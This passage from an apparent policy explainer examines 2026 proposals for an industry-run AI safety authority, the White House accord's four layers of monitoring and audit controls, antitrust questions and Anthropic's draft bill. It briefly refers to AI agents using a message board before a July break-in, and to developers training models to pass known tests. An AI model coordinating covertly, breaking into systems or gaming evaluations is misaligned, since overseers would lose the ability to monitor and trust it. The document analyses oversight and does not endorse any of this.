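Government supervision would not guarantee independence either. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor would be under political control. He therefore relies on the regulator's board for independence, because its independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so the companies could not choose a friendly candidate alone, but they could block one they disliked.

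Under Hassabis's design, the regulator would at first develop the tests with the companies, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The reported September plan has no comparable provision.

The possible leaders of the September authority included people with government experience and people with ties to the industry. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has funded campaigns against state AI laws. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. METR investigates some of the companies that would run the authority, so Barnes would have to keep the two roles separate. Nothing public shows whether independent members would have a majority.

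### Meta, Nvidia and smaller developers

Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a government regulator, and both have commercial reasons to. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Meta had already refused to sign the EU's code of practice. But five days after The Information published its report, both men signed the White House accord, which promises outside audits. At the signing, Zuckerberg supported the audits and spoke of the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Both men therefore seem to object more to government power over releases than to outside checks.

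Other critics fear that the authority would become a barrier to entry and exclude competitors, especially developers of open models, which anyone can download, from writing the standards. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source representatives seats on the board. He would still have the most capable open models tested, because he expects dangerous abilities to appear in open models within 18 months, and governments could not then control who uses them.

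Thomas's plan gives open-model developers more reason to worry, because companies that deploy open models would have to follow the supervisor's rules but would have no part in the self-regulator. He proposes reducing their costs by testing open models at public expense and keeping a register of those that pass, which would address the complaint about cost but not the one about representation.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere went further and accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the dispute over the rules was about "who writes them, who gets to participate". Thomas replies to this kind of objection by giving a vote to startups that train large enough models, and by electing industry board members instead of giving each company a seat. He admits that established companies would try to set the membership boundary in their own favor, so he would have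 the government supervisor set it. The September authority would set the boundary itself, which makes Gomez's objection harder to answer.

### Competition law

Anthropic proposed an antitrust waiver, which OpenAI thought unnecessary. Whether the companies need one depends partly on what the authority would do. Publishing a testing method or a list of qualified auditors restricts competition very little, but punishing a competitor for breaking the authority's rules comes much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

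An AI authority without government backing could end up like the chemical industry's association in the 1990s, able to write rules but afraid to enforce them. Coordinating the pace of progress, as Amodei has called for, would be even riskier than enforcing safety rules, because it concerns output directly.

Thomas proposes two ways to reduce the risk. Congress could pass an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The new body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them. Both options would require government involvement, which the September plan lacks.

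An exemption could also protect the conduct Gomez fears, such as large developers agreeing on tests that only they can afford. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only named safety activities and required companies to publish their agreements.

Government backing also raises a legal problem. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that FINRA itself is unconstitutional and that a body modelled on it would be too. Thomas accepts that a private body's rules cannot bind companies unless the government approves them, and some courts have suggested that the government must also be able to edit them. The supervisor he proposes would have both powers. Critics could still argue, as an earlier Washington Examiner article did, that this gives a private body too much authority. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the idea for frontier AI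 because the technology changes faster than federal agencies normally write rules.

### Whether another body would add anything

李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted a new body would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions in response to public worry. The Forum's experience supports this doubt, since it had no way to check whether members followed its advice on AI agents. The new authority would add something important if it inspected its members, but it is unclear from the reports whether it will.

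*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) supports a new regulator but warns that industry funding could undermine it. The paper compares an industry-funded regulator to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes separating the funding, so that money from outside the industry would pay for writing the definition of "safe" and AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Public-interest institutions would carry out the tests.

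Access matters as much as money, since a regulator can evaluate only what companies let it see. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting multi-year funding and access to models, including internal ones, in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also propose certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, which can go out of date when the model changes. This approach would suit agents better than a test before release. However, a regulator with early access to every leading model would become a valuable target for spies, and some of its findings would have to stay secret.

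Supporters respond to the fear that industry would capture the regulator by noting that companies already influence policy through private lobbying. Thomas argues that a supervised body would replace some of this lobbying with a formal public process. That argument applies to the July proposal, in which the government has a role, but it gives little support to the September one unless the companies choose to open their meetings and drafts to outsiders.

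### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
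- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

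A federal task force is now following up on it. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and that its job includes keeping the United States ahead in AI. That goal could conflict with publicising an American company's failures. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter.

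On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement. The last two columns of the table follow from the accord's design:

| Date | What companies agreed to do | What it could reveal | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team | Alerts that staff ignored, controls that do not work | Managers and the board committee |
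| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Faults that the company's own staff missed | The board committee |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting controls in place | How the company plans to monitor its models | Anyone, if the announcement is public and detailed |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for controls | Controls that fall short of the company's own rules | Internal team and auditor |
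| January 31, 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the company is keeping the accord | The committee's members |

The last commitment is loosely worded, since the companies "will aim to" hold these meetings by the deadline. None of the dates applies to sending an auditor's findings to the task force, other developers or the public.

An internal team that checked how OpenAI handled alerts might have told its incident leaders about the agents' message board before the July break-in. Directors who received regular reports could also have asked why the tests were continuing. But Hugging Face would still have had to wait for OpenAI to tell it, and Anthropic would not have known to search its own records. INPO's inspectors also reported privately, but the heads of other nuclear utilities heard every plant's grade once a year. Under the accord, competitors would share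 findings only if they decided to discuss them at their regular meetings.

The timing also weakens the link between the accord and the planned authority. Companies must choose their auditors by the end of December, probably before the authority has approved any, so each company will decide for itself who is qualified and independent. The authority may later find it awkward to reject an auditor that one of its founders has already hired.

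According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a bill that Anthropic drafted would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review the largest developers and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. Companies would also have to report major safety incidents. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model was a foreseeable cause of catastrophe in the near future, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's SB 53. This power is much weaker than the immediate block Amodei had wanted in July. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so its effect on early warning would depend on whether it defined a major incident more broadly than California does. In November it was still an early private draft, competing with several others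 in Congress.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere signed the separate, voluntary "Paris call for AI safety and security", which six governments also backed. The signatories agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez objects to who controls the rules, not to safety promises in general. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises or who would receive the warnings.
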